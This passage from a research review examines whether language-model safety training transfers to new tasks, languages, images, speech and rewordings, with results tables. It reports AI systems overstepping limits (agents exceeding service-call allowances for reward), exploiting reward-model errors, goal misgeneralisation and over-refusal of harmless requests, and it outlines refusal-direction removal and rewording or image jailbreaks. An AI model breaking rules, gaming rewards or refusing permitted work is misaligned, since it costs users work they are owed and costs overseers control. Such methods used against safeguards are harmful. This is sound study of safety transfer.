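Slutzky and colleagues concede that they studied only imitation, that the theorem covers coping with disturbances but not avoiding forbidden situations, and that the Lipschitz constant is a proxy for transfer. Their experiments cover somewhat more than the theorem does, but none tests refusal.

Unlike a control policy, a policy of refusing everything stays the same from task to task, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and it transfers perfectly. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that has to be both safe and useful. It is more relevant to a hospital assistant, which must decide which records to open for whom, than to a chatbot that can refuse a whole class of requests. Exact imitation is also a stricter standard than safety. A quadcopter that flies wider around a cube than its teacher makes an imitation error but is no less safe.

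The steepness of a relationship also depends on how one describes the tasks. Two requests with similar wording may have very different purposes, and if a model already represents the purpose, the safe response may follow simply from it. A pretrained model probably has many such representations. Slutzky and colleagues themselves suggest learning descriptions of tasks and risks that simplify the relationship between them. If pretraining has already produced some of these descriptions, safety could transfer better in large language models than in a network that starts with only a list of numbers.

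The experiments also don't measure the negative transfer gap. For customer management, that would mean comparing how often the student of the safe teacher and its twin, the student of the unsafe teacher, break the rules on new tasks. The benchmark includes programs that check for this, but the published results compare imitation errors. A student that gives half the required warnings imitates its teacher badly but is still safer than a twin that gives none. Transfer could therefore be positive in this experiment even though it shows safety transferring poorly.

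*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to this comparison, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained as an agent on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, it could get more done by exceeding its allowance of calls to an outside service. One version of the agent trained on task reward alone, while another lost a point whenever it broke a rule. Shen then gave both versions 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed during the work. Both versions did all the actual work, but the one trained with the penalty, which had learned safety on resource limits, finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other.

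This is positive transfer of safety to a different kind of rule, with no loss of skill. But in several of Shen's tests, training on task reward alone had made violations more common, so part of the 36-point difference may come from the twin becoming less safe. Shen's agent could also read the rules in its instructions, while the Llama student had to infer them. A willingness to follow stated rules may transfer easily even if unstated rules are hard to extend to new tasks.

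### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

A wider dispute concerns AI systems much more capable than these students. Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Alignment here means that a system has the goals its developers intended. He expects that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far beyond its training, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

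Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons hold everywhere, so a system can learn them from almost any training. He sees nothing comparable that draws its goals towards the ones its developers want. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them hunger and a desire for sex rather than an explicit wish to spread their genes. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting the spread of their genes as their aim.

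Later writers add that the results of a model's actions can correct its mistakes of skill, but not its mistakes of value. If the hospital's assistant misspells a patient's name, the search returns nothing and the assistant tries again. If it opens a record that the user has no right to see, the search succeeds and nothing in the result shows the mistake. Only a person, or a rule that a person wrote, can correct it. General ability also helps with nearly every training task, including badly designed ones, whereas training for good values has to reward the right thing quite precisely.

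Researchers have seen a small version of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so reaching the coin and reaching the wall earned the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that learned to head for the wall can run and jump as well as before but still miss the coin. More training with the coin at the wall would not help, because both behaviours would still earn the same reward.

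Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues mainly that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models are often just a small addition to a language model, yet they work well enough to guide its training. People write constantly about what they value, so a model learns human values during pretraining with almost no additional training. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, but an agent that is unsure how to reach a goal has no equally simple fallback.

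This argument is strongest for refusal, which mostly requires recognising a bad outcome and declining to help. It is weaker where caution can also do harm, as when an assistant that assumes the worst whenever it is unsure turns away patients who ask for their own files. Millidge also acknowledges that a model trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, and says that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that chooses actions.

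Soares and Millidge both expect capable models to understand human values. But Soares considers a model's good answers to moral questions weak evidence about its goals, because a model can understand what people want without having the same goals. Millidge's best evidence concerns models used as judges, such as reward models, while Soares is worried about models that act. The main question is whether a model's understanding of what is good controls its actions, and whether it will still do so as the model becomes more capable.

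Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to how far people expect AI to learn on its own. If people give feedback on each new idea, an AI's understanding of their preferences can keep up with its abilities. But an AI that generates ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them without supervision creates its own domain shift, because it gains options that nobody considered during its training. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he still leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build systems that learn this way.

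Experiments on current models have had mixed results. In some, good conduct generalized widely from narrow training, but in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the training data.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A useful experiment would test whether a model in a new domain can do a harmful task, whether it identifies the task as harmful when asked, and whether it refrains when it has the chance to act. A model that can do the task but does not identify it as harmful would fit the coverage argument, while one that identifies the harm and does the task anyway would better fit Soares's account. Models that refuse a request in chat but carry it out with tools come close to the latter, although they may just fail to apply their judgement while filling in a function call.

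Repeating this with increasingly capable models, all with the same safety training, would test the two views more directly. If Millidge is right, models that understand more should behave better, and their advantage over their twins should hold or grow. If Soares is right about how goals form, that advantage should shrink as the models become skilled in new domains, even while their answers to moral questions improve.

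Testing the theory of Slutzky and colleagues requires different experiments. One is to keep adding training tasks. If the problem is mainly that training covers too few tasks, the safe student's error on new tasks should fall quickly towards the other student's. If safe behaviour is more complicated, the error should stay higher for much longer. Another is to put the safety rules in the safe student's prompt. If the gap between the students then disappears, the difficulty was in working out the rules, and developers could avoid much of it by stating them.

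Tests on present models cannot settle Soares's prediction about much more capable ones. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. He also admits that he thinks most of the advance warning has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. Byrnes likewise holds that the turn has not yet happened and that studying the language models of his day could not resolve the question.

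## Training experiments across languages

Translating a harmful request doesn't change the right response, so comparing languages is a fairly clean way to test transfer. Researchers train a model to be safe in some languages, test it in others, and compare the results with the same model's results before that training.

### Two early results that disagreed

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on harmful prompts paired with ethical answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the English examples cut the harmful compliance rate in English from 86% to 43%. The average rate for Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell only from 75% to 71%. In five low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu), the average went from 80.4% to 81.6%, so the safety training did not transfer. The low-resource figures are rough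 because the rate excludes irrelevant answers, which made up about three quarters of the model's output in those languages.

Training in the target language did not help much either. After fine-tuning on Kamba, the model fulfilled 75% of harmful requests in Kamba, compared with 74% before. Fine-tuning on ten languages lowered the average rate for low-resource languages to 70.6%, while the average for high-resource languages fell from 77.4% to 57.4%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which had included little text in the low-resource languages. As evidence, they repeated the ten-language fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and its low-resource rate was 2.4 points lower. But its high-resource rate was lower by the same amount, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap. Poor training data may be part of the explanation, since the Kamba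 examples were machine translations.

A few months later, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, reported nearly the opposite. They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then asked models to continue toxic prompts in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represented similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how reliably they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal activations. Matching accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity (r = 0.73), as one would expect if training helps less in languages that the model represents less like the training language.

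Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its toxicity rate fell from 55.5% to 21.4%, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. The choice of languages explains some of it, because the tool Li and colleagues used to score toxicity did not cover low-resource languages. But Shen and colleagues found little transfer even to Spanish and French, which were among the languages that benefited most in Li and colleagues' study.

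The two tasks differ more. A model can continue a text without toxicity just by making certain words and ideas less likely, and Li and colleagues traced much of the toxic output in all 17 languages to the same few dozen neurons. A model that refuses must understand an instruction, recognise the harm in it and write an appropriate reply, and the Llama 2 base model often failed to understand the instruction. The training method may matter too, since supervised fine-tuning includes no rejected answers. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised detoxification carried over poorly to new languages. But Shen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning from English preferences, and the low-resource average barely changed (79.2%), so preference training is not enough on its own.

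### Removing refusal and training it again

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used the method from one of these studies, DPO, to teach the task from the other, refusal. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages. Each prompt has a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant reply as the rejected one.

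Krasnodębska and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which others had removed refusal. To remove it, one finds the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. One then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. The researchers retrained these models on different mixtures of languages and tested them on 1,400 new harmful prompts per language. The training and test prompts cover the same 14 kinds of harm, and the same process generated both, so they differ in little except language. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

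The table shows harmful compliance rates. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, although all have far more text available than Kamba.

| Training after stripping | Pairs | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource |
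|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

Averaged over all 12 languages, the share of harmful requests that the 70B model fulfilled fell from 67.9% to 5.1% with English-only training and to 0.5% with training in all the languages. After English-only training, the model still fulfilled 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and the Slovenian rate is high enough to support that conclusion.

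But the negative transfer gap for the six lower-resource languages is 9.1 − 68.7, or about −60 points, and even in Slovenian it is −53 points. English-only training removed about 87% of the harmful compliance in these languages, so transfer was strongly positive, though the model remained less safe in them than in English. This also fits the prediction that transfer helps less as distance from the training data grows, since the same training removed nearly all harmful compliance in English and about 98% in the other five higher-resource languages.

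The 12-language run used 12 times as many pairs as the English run, so its advantage could come partly from having more data. The six-language run helps separate the effect of data size from that of language. It used six times as much data as the English run, none of it in the lower-resource languages, and the average for those languages fell from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding those languages only doubled the data, but the average fell to 0.8%. This suggests that examples in the target language contributed something that more data in other languages did not, as the theory predicts. Small differences deserve little weight, though, since the 70B model fulfilled 8.3% of Polish requests after the run without English, which included Polish, compared with 2.1% after English-only training.

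Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but their table contradicts this for the 8B model. Its overall average was 3.5% after training on all 12 languages and 2.5% after training on English alone, which used one-twelfth as much data. The lowest average, 2.1%, came from training on every language except English.

Every test prompt in RefusEU is harmful, so these figures do not measure over-refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues also checked that the retrained models could still answer multiple-choice questions and do simple writing tasks, and the multiple-choice scores mostly changed by less than a percentage point. But these tasks do not resemble harmful requests, so they do not test the prediction that negative transfer shows up as over-refusal.

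### Equal amounts of data in every language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the stripped 8B model on one language at a time, always with 2,889 pairs, which removes the difference in data size. The table shows the harmful compliance rate in the training language and the average rate across the other 11.

| Training language | Same language | Other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
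| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

In all 132 pairings of one of these languages for training with another for testing, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests after training than before. The smallest improvement came from training in Slovenian and testing in German, where the rate fell from 26.2% to 17.1%. These results show no sign of negative transfer on harmful requests among these languages.

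English was the best source language by a clear margin. In seven of the other 11 languages, the model fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests after English training than after the same amount of training in the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, it fulfilled 0.4% of harmful requests after English training, compared with 4.9% after Portuguese training. The theory predicts that data in the target language should help most, so this result counts against a simple version of that prediction.

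How well the model knows the source language seems to matter more for safety transfer than how closely the two languages are related. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, citing Portuguese with Spanish and Polish with Czech. Rates of harmful compliance for those pairs are fairly low, but English training lowered the rate in each of the four languages further than training in its relative did. Latvian and Lithuanian are also close relatives, yet each was a poor source for the other. Differences in how well the model knows each language also make transfer unequal in the two directions. English training removed 89% of harmful compliance in Latvian, while Latvian training removed only 53% in English.

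English-only training may have succeeded because the model learned to switch to English when it detects harm, and so did not need to refuse in other languages. After this training, the 8B model often replied in English to people who wrote in another language. The share of replies in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The safety score counts an English refusal as a success even when the harmful request was in Slovak. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, and English-only training left it with more harmful compliance in the lower-resource group. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that making small models keep to the user's language can reduce their safety. These results fit the explanation, but a direct test would have to compare English and Slovak replies from the same model.

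### What remains after refusal is stripped

Removing the refusal direction is an easy way to make a near-identical model that rarely refuses, but that model has still had safety training. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to refuse, and the released 70B model fulfilled only 7.4% of the RefusEU requests in Slovenian. Removing the refusal direction probably leaves much of that training in place, including some ability to recognise harmful requests and to phrase refusals in several languages. If so, training on the English pairs may have restored an existing multilingual ability to refuse instead of creating one. The 60-point improvement would then be a poor guide to how much English examples can help a model that has never had safety training.

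Stripped models may also still refuse some requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested stripped versions of four models in six languages. The stripped Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 82% to 85% of harmful prompts, but the stripped Llama 3.3, a close relative of the 70B model in RefusEU, did so for only 30% to 35%. Leftover refusal has the opposite effect on the measurement. It lowers the rate before retraining, so the gap looks smaller than it would with a fully compliant twin. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

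For a controlled comparison, Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, chosen according to the Olmo 3 recipe, and the other received 20,000 ordinary multilingual instructions. An AI judge then compared how the two copies answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In English, the copy without safety data scored 57.9%, where 50% would be a tie. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it scored between 39.5% and 43.8%.

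English safety data therefore made the model less helpful on borderline requests in English but not in the other four languages. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' interpretation that a safety mechanism fails to engage outside English, but it is weak evidence about safety itself because this comparison included no harmful requests. The scores below 50% are also odd if the safety data had no effect in those languages, since two equally helpful models should each score about 50%. The two sets of 20,000 examples probably also differed in ways unrelated to safety, such as the length or detail of their answers. Testing the same two models on harmful requests would provide almost exactly the measurement that RefusEU lacks.

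### Languages that the model knows less well

Several recent experiments cover non-European languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the released Qwen3-8B further safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it on two sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF. The released model already had safety training, so the comparison measures the effect of the additional training. The table shows harmful compliance in six languages left out of that training, before and after supervised fine-tuning.

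| Test language | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before | PKU-SafeRLHF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Vietnamese | 10.5% | 4.8% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| Korean | 13.3% | 5.7% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 16.6% |

Transfer was positive in the four better-resourced languages and absent in Swahili. The theory predicts the Swahili result if the model does not recognise harmful requests in Swahili as harmful, but the model could also recognise that they are harmful and fail to act on that.

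Javanese is harder to explain because the results differ between the two tests. The gap on MultiJail is +16 points, which is negative transfer by the strict definition, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it is slightly below zero. Qin and colleagues also tried DPO and five other kinds of preference training. All of them raised the Javanese rate on MultiJail, by between 1 and 7 points, and lowered it on PKU-SafeRLHF. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, but the runs share a model and test prompts, so they are not independent. The harm may be specific to the kinds of request in MultiJail. The model may also have learned to help whenever the familiar cues of harm are missing, which is the exception the theory allows, but nobody has shown that this happened in Javanese.

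The effect of safety training can depend on the quality of the examples as well as their language, and bad refusal examples can make a model less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes one in which researchers trained open multilingual models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. The jailbreak success rate rose by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering out the ambiguous refusals reduced the harm.

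Transfer is hard to measure in languages that a model can barely write. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and on English translations of the same prompts. An AI judge scored Llama 3.1 8B's language quality at 74.1 out of 100 in English and 8.4 in the African languages. Many replies to harmful requests gave no help because the replies were garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a model look safer than it is.

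*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, comparing an untuned model with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The untuned model already had a very high refusal rate because it could not write fluent Hausa, so safety training could raise the rate very little. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more fluent and its refusals more complete. DPO made it better at refusing only the requests it should, but did not reward good writing. None of the versions was safe, helpful and fluent at once.

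Training in the target language can still work if the model knows that language reasonably well. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small multilingual models on prompts and suitable answers in the ten African languages and English, then tested them on scenarios that were not in the training data. Both models began to replace garbled replies with proper refusals or redirections. One of them, Tiny Aya Earth, also got better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages. Its score on a measure that combines missed harms with false alarms rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, although the training examples had no safety labels. This result is better than the one in Kamba two years earlier, probably because the multilingual models were stronger and native speakers had checked the translations.

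Gains in fluency complicate the comparison with a twin, as do gains in following instructions. A model that learns to write better Hausa during safety training may refuse more often than its twin and still fulfil more harmful requests, because the twin's answers are gibberish. Under the formula, this result is negative transfer.

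## Training experiments with images, speech and reworded requests

Unlike a translated request, which is still text, a photograph or recording reaches the model in a different form. A reworded request may differ from a familiar one by only a word or two. As with translation, the right response stays the same, so these experiments test whether refusal depends on a request's meaning or its form.

### How a picture reaches a language model

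Developers usually build an open vision-language model from three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector, often a very small neural network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted vectors along with the user's text and writes an answer. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write this as

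y = L(e_T, P(V(x_I)))

Here x_I is the picture, V the encoder, P the projector, e_T the vectors for the user's words, L the language model and y the answer. Developers connect these parts by training on captioned pictures and questions about pictures, few of which are harmful. Any refusals therefore come mostly from the language model's earlier training on text.

If the projector turns a photograph of a gun into vectors similar to those for a written description of one, the photograph should trigger refusal too. But this training rewards only correct text about the picture, which the model can learn to produce even if the picture's vectors aren't close to those of the matching words. In that case, the layers that start a refusal may not respond to the picture.

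Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that refuse harmful text also refuse harmful images, using 20,531 pictures with machine-written captions. They gave three models either the picture or the caption and asked for a description of the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat refused for 87% of the captions about guns but only 6% of the pictures of guns. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 52% and 2%. Given captions, each model refused about as often as its language model did alone, so adding vision had not damaged refusal of text.

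Some of the pictures show only alcohol or cigarettes, which are harmless to describe, so some refusals of captions may be over-refusals. The test still measures whether the same behaviour carries over from words to pictures. The study did not include an otherwise identical model without safety training, but this hardly matters, because safety training can't have raised the refusal rate by more than 6 percentage points in a model that declines for at most 6% of pictures. Transfer was therefore close to absent, as the second prediction leads us to expect when a model does not recognise the cues.

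In the layers where refusal starts, a picture and its caption produced quite different activations. Adding the caption's average activation to the picture's made the models refuse more often, although this comes close to giving the model the caption. A better test was to train a new model to produce similar activations for a picture and its caption. Trained without any safety examples containing images, this model refused 9% to 31% of pictures, depending on the subject, which is between half and three-quarters of the rate at which its language model refused captions. Some of the gain came from related text that the model retrieved for each picture.

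### Training on text after adding vision

The language models in that study received safety training before anyone attached an image encoder. Chakraborty and colleagues instead started with complete LLaVA models and trained the language model further on text alone. Their method, unlearning, makes harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. For comparison, they also trained on images paired with text, using either unlearning or ordinary refusal examples. The table shows harmful compliance rates for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by a safety classifier. The Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailBreakV tests combine images with text.

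| Further training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusal examples, FigStep images | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Refusal examples, JailBreakV images | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning had a negative transfer gap of −68 points on one image test and −36 on the other, so transfer was strongly positive. It also worked better than any of the training with images. Refusal training on FigStep, a small set of pictures of written requests, barely helped with other kinds of image. Training on the more varied JailBreakV images worked much better, though the miniJailBreakV test comes from the same collection. Target data seem to help only if they cover enough kinds of harm.

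Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary text refusals for comparison, so the success may be due to unlearning rather than to the use of text. Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely whatever the prompt, and this may transfer more easily than the ability to recognise a harmful request. Li and colleagues found similarly broad transfer when they trained models to avoid toxic text in one language. Results also depend on the test used, and a FigStep-unlearned model refused for only 4% to 21% of the pictures that Xu and colleagues made themselves.

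*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between text and images, in both directions, on three models that connect vision to language in different ways. After unlearning on text, all three gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of FigStep images. After unlearning on images, they still gave harmful answers to 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8% of text requests. The 13.9% was LLaVA's rate, down from 36.1%, so transfer from images to text was positive but incomplete. However, the tests differed between the two directions, and a few of the 72 text requests, such as one about controlled demolition in mining, are arguably harmless.

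The protection from text unlearning was also fragile. Balaji and colleagues report that pictures of text in more varied styles brought back up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour. They also give a much lower figure, 19.2%. Their two scoring methods often disagree, partly because one counts garbled answers as harmful. For transfer from images to text, updating only the parts of LLaVA most involved in both kinds of input cut what remained from 13.9% to 1.4%. The unlearning examples were the same, so this supports the fifth prediction, that the training method matters as well as the distance.

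Those models are several years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to 53.3% when only the picture revealed it. They then read 200 failures. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture, as the second prediction describes. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous thing without treating the request as risky. In one case it named a firearm and then gave advice on changing its parts. To refuse, the model must therefore connect an object to harm as well as recognise it.

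### Safety training that teaches the opening word

Developers can also include harmful images in the safety training itself. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined what models learned from this training and cast doubt on its apparently very good results. In VLGuard, a widely used training set of images with questions, more than 80% of the harmless questions began with the same common question word, while all the questions beginning with "share" were harmful. A model could therefore do well on VLGuard by using the first word and ignoring the picture.

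Chen and colleagues rephrased test questions so that the opening word pointed to the wrong response, and compared LLaVA-1.5 with and without safety training. They counted a rephrased harmful request as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, rephrased | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
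| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Refusal training on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning on VLGuard | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

With one attempt instead of three, the refusal-trained model fulfilled 25% of the rephrased harmful requests, still far more than the original 0.2%.

With the untrained model as the twin, the negative transfer gap for rephrased harmful requests is 55.0 − 90.3, or −35 points. The safety training still helped, but much less than it did on the original test. For rephrased harmless requests, the gap is +91 points, which is severe negative transfer. A single word was enough to cause this over-refusal, which is the kind the third prediction describes.

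The model was more likely to help when a request opened with a word typical of harmless questions, so it had also learned something close to the exception to the second prediction, which is to help when the cues of harm are missing. It was still safer than its counterpart, which fulfilled nearly every harmful request.

Unlearning did much better on both kinds of error, but it rarely taught the model to refuse. The unlearned model in the table refused 5% of the original harmful requests and answered 94% with something irrelevant. Irrelevant answers do no harm, but someone who asks for help in a crisis would get neither a refusal nor an explanation.

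### Speech

Audio models work similarly, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. They often refuse harmful requests less when the requests are spoken rather than typed, but the drop is usually smaller than with pictures. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1.0% of harmful requests as text and 6.9% when they were spoken in a neutral voice. For Typhoon-audio, the rates were 56.4% and 84.2%. The direction can vary by model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2-Audio gave more toxic answers to text, though both differences were modest.

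*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) suggests that refusal is weaker partly because speech reaches the language model in a region of its input space that text safety training covered poorly. However, the paper's evidence differs between models.

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen audio models for safety on questions converted to speech. One version learned complete answers to 1,400 questions. Another learned only the first word of the answer, which was "I" (as in "I'm sorry") for harmful questions and the model's usual opening for harmless ones. Its harmless questions were harmful ones with a few words changed. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

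| Model | Training | Harmful compliance, speech with a text prompt | Harmful compliance, text only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | None | 56.7% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| | Complete answers | 24.9% | 36.3% | 0.4% |
| | First word | 7.6% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 28.1% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| | Complete answers | 19.7% | 36.1% | 0.7% |
| | First word | 2.6% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 10.0% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
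| | Complete answers | 34.0% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| | First word | 2.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

Training on complete answers made Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio safer with speech but less safe with text. The gaps on text are +17 and +25 points, which meets the strict definition of negative transfer. The models complied with harmful requests rather than refusing harmless ones. The theory does not predict this, because the models already recognised harmful text and the right response had not changed. But the twins here had already learned to refuse most harmful typed requests, and the new training may have overwritten some of that learning. The training examples may also have been poor. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe even with speech, the form it had trained on, so in its case the training itself failed.

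First-word training helped with both speech and text, but it also increased over-refusal. The increase was larger when Yang and colleagues replaced the closely matched harmless questions with unrelated ones, with Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal at 16.6% instead of 10.1%. If harmful and harmless examples differ in only a few words, a model has fewer shortcuts to rely on, like the opening word in VLGuard. Changing the model's activations directly, with the same matched questions, reduced over-refusal to 2.1% and kept most of the safety gain. These tests used plain questions, but in real recordings background sound can also change what a request means. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the example of speech that sounds harmful until the background noise reveals an emergency response.

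### Adding examples of a new wording

Refusal can also weaken when an English text request changes tense, or when a request is written as code or in another notation. "Jailbroken" described this as mismatched generalization. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured the effect of tense and then tried to repair it. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled none of their harmful requests when asked directly, but fulfilled 74% when the requests were put in the past tense and each was attempted 20 times.

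They then fine-tuned the model on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. Every run used the same refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals as a share of the added data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Harmful compliance, reworded | Over-refusal |
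|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0 | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

This strongly supports the fourth prediction, that a little target data should close much of the gap. A few hundred examples nearly eliminated harmful compliance on requests the model had not seen in training. But the same examples caused negative transfer on harmless requests unless the training data also included many ordinary conversations, and even with 7,500 of these, the model still refused 22% of harmless requests. Matched harmless examples, like those used for the audio models, might achieve the same balance with less data, but this experiment did not include any.

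The test requests came from the same benchmark as the training requests, and the same model had reworded both. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the repair would extend to code, other notations or wordings left out of training. Xiao and colleagues' repair for images gives some idea of how well a repair works on inputs less like the training data. They kept the model's weights fixed and used 300 harmful examples from a benchmark called VLSBench to train a single vector to add to its activations. The share of unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B then fell from 34.1% to 1.5% on VLSBench, but only from 92.5% to 64.5% on similar combinations of harmless text and unsafe images from another benchmark, HoliSafe.

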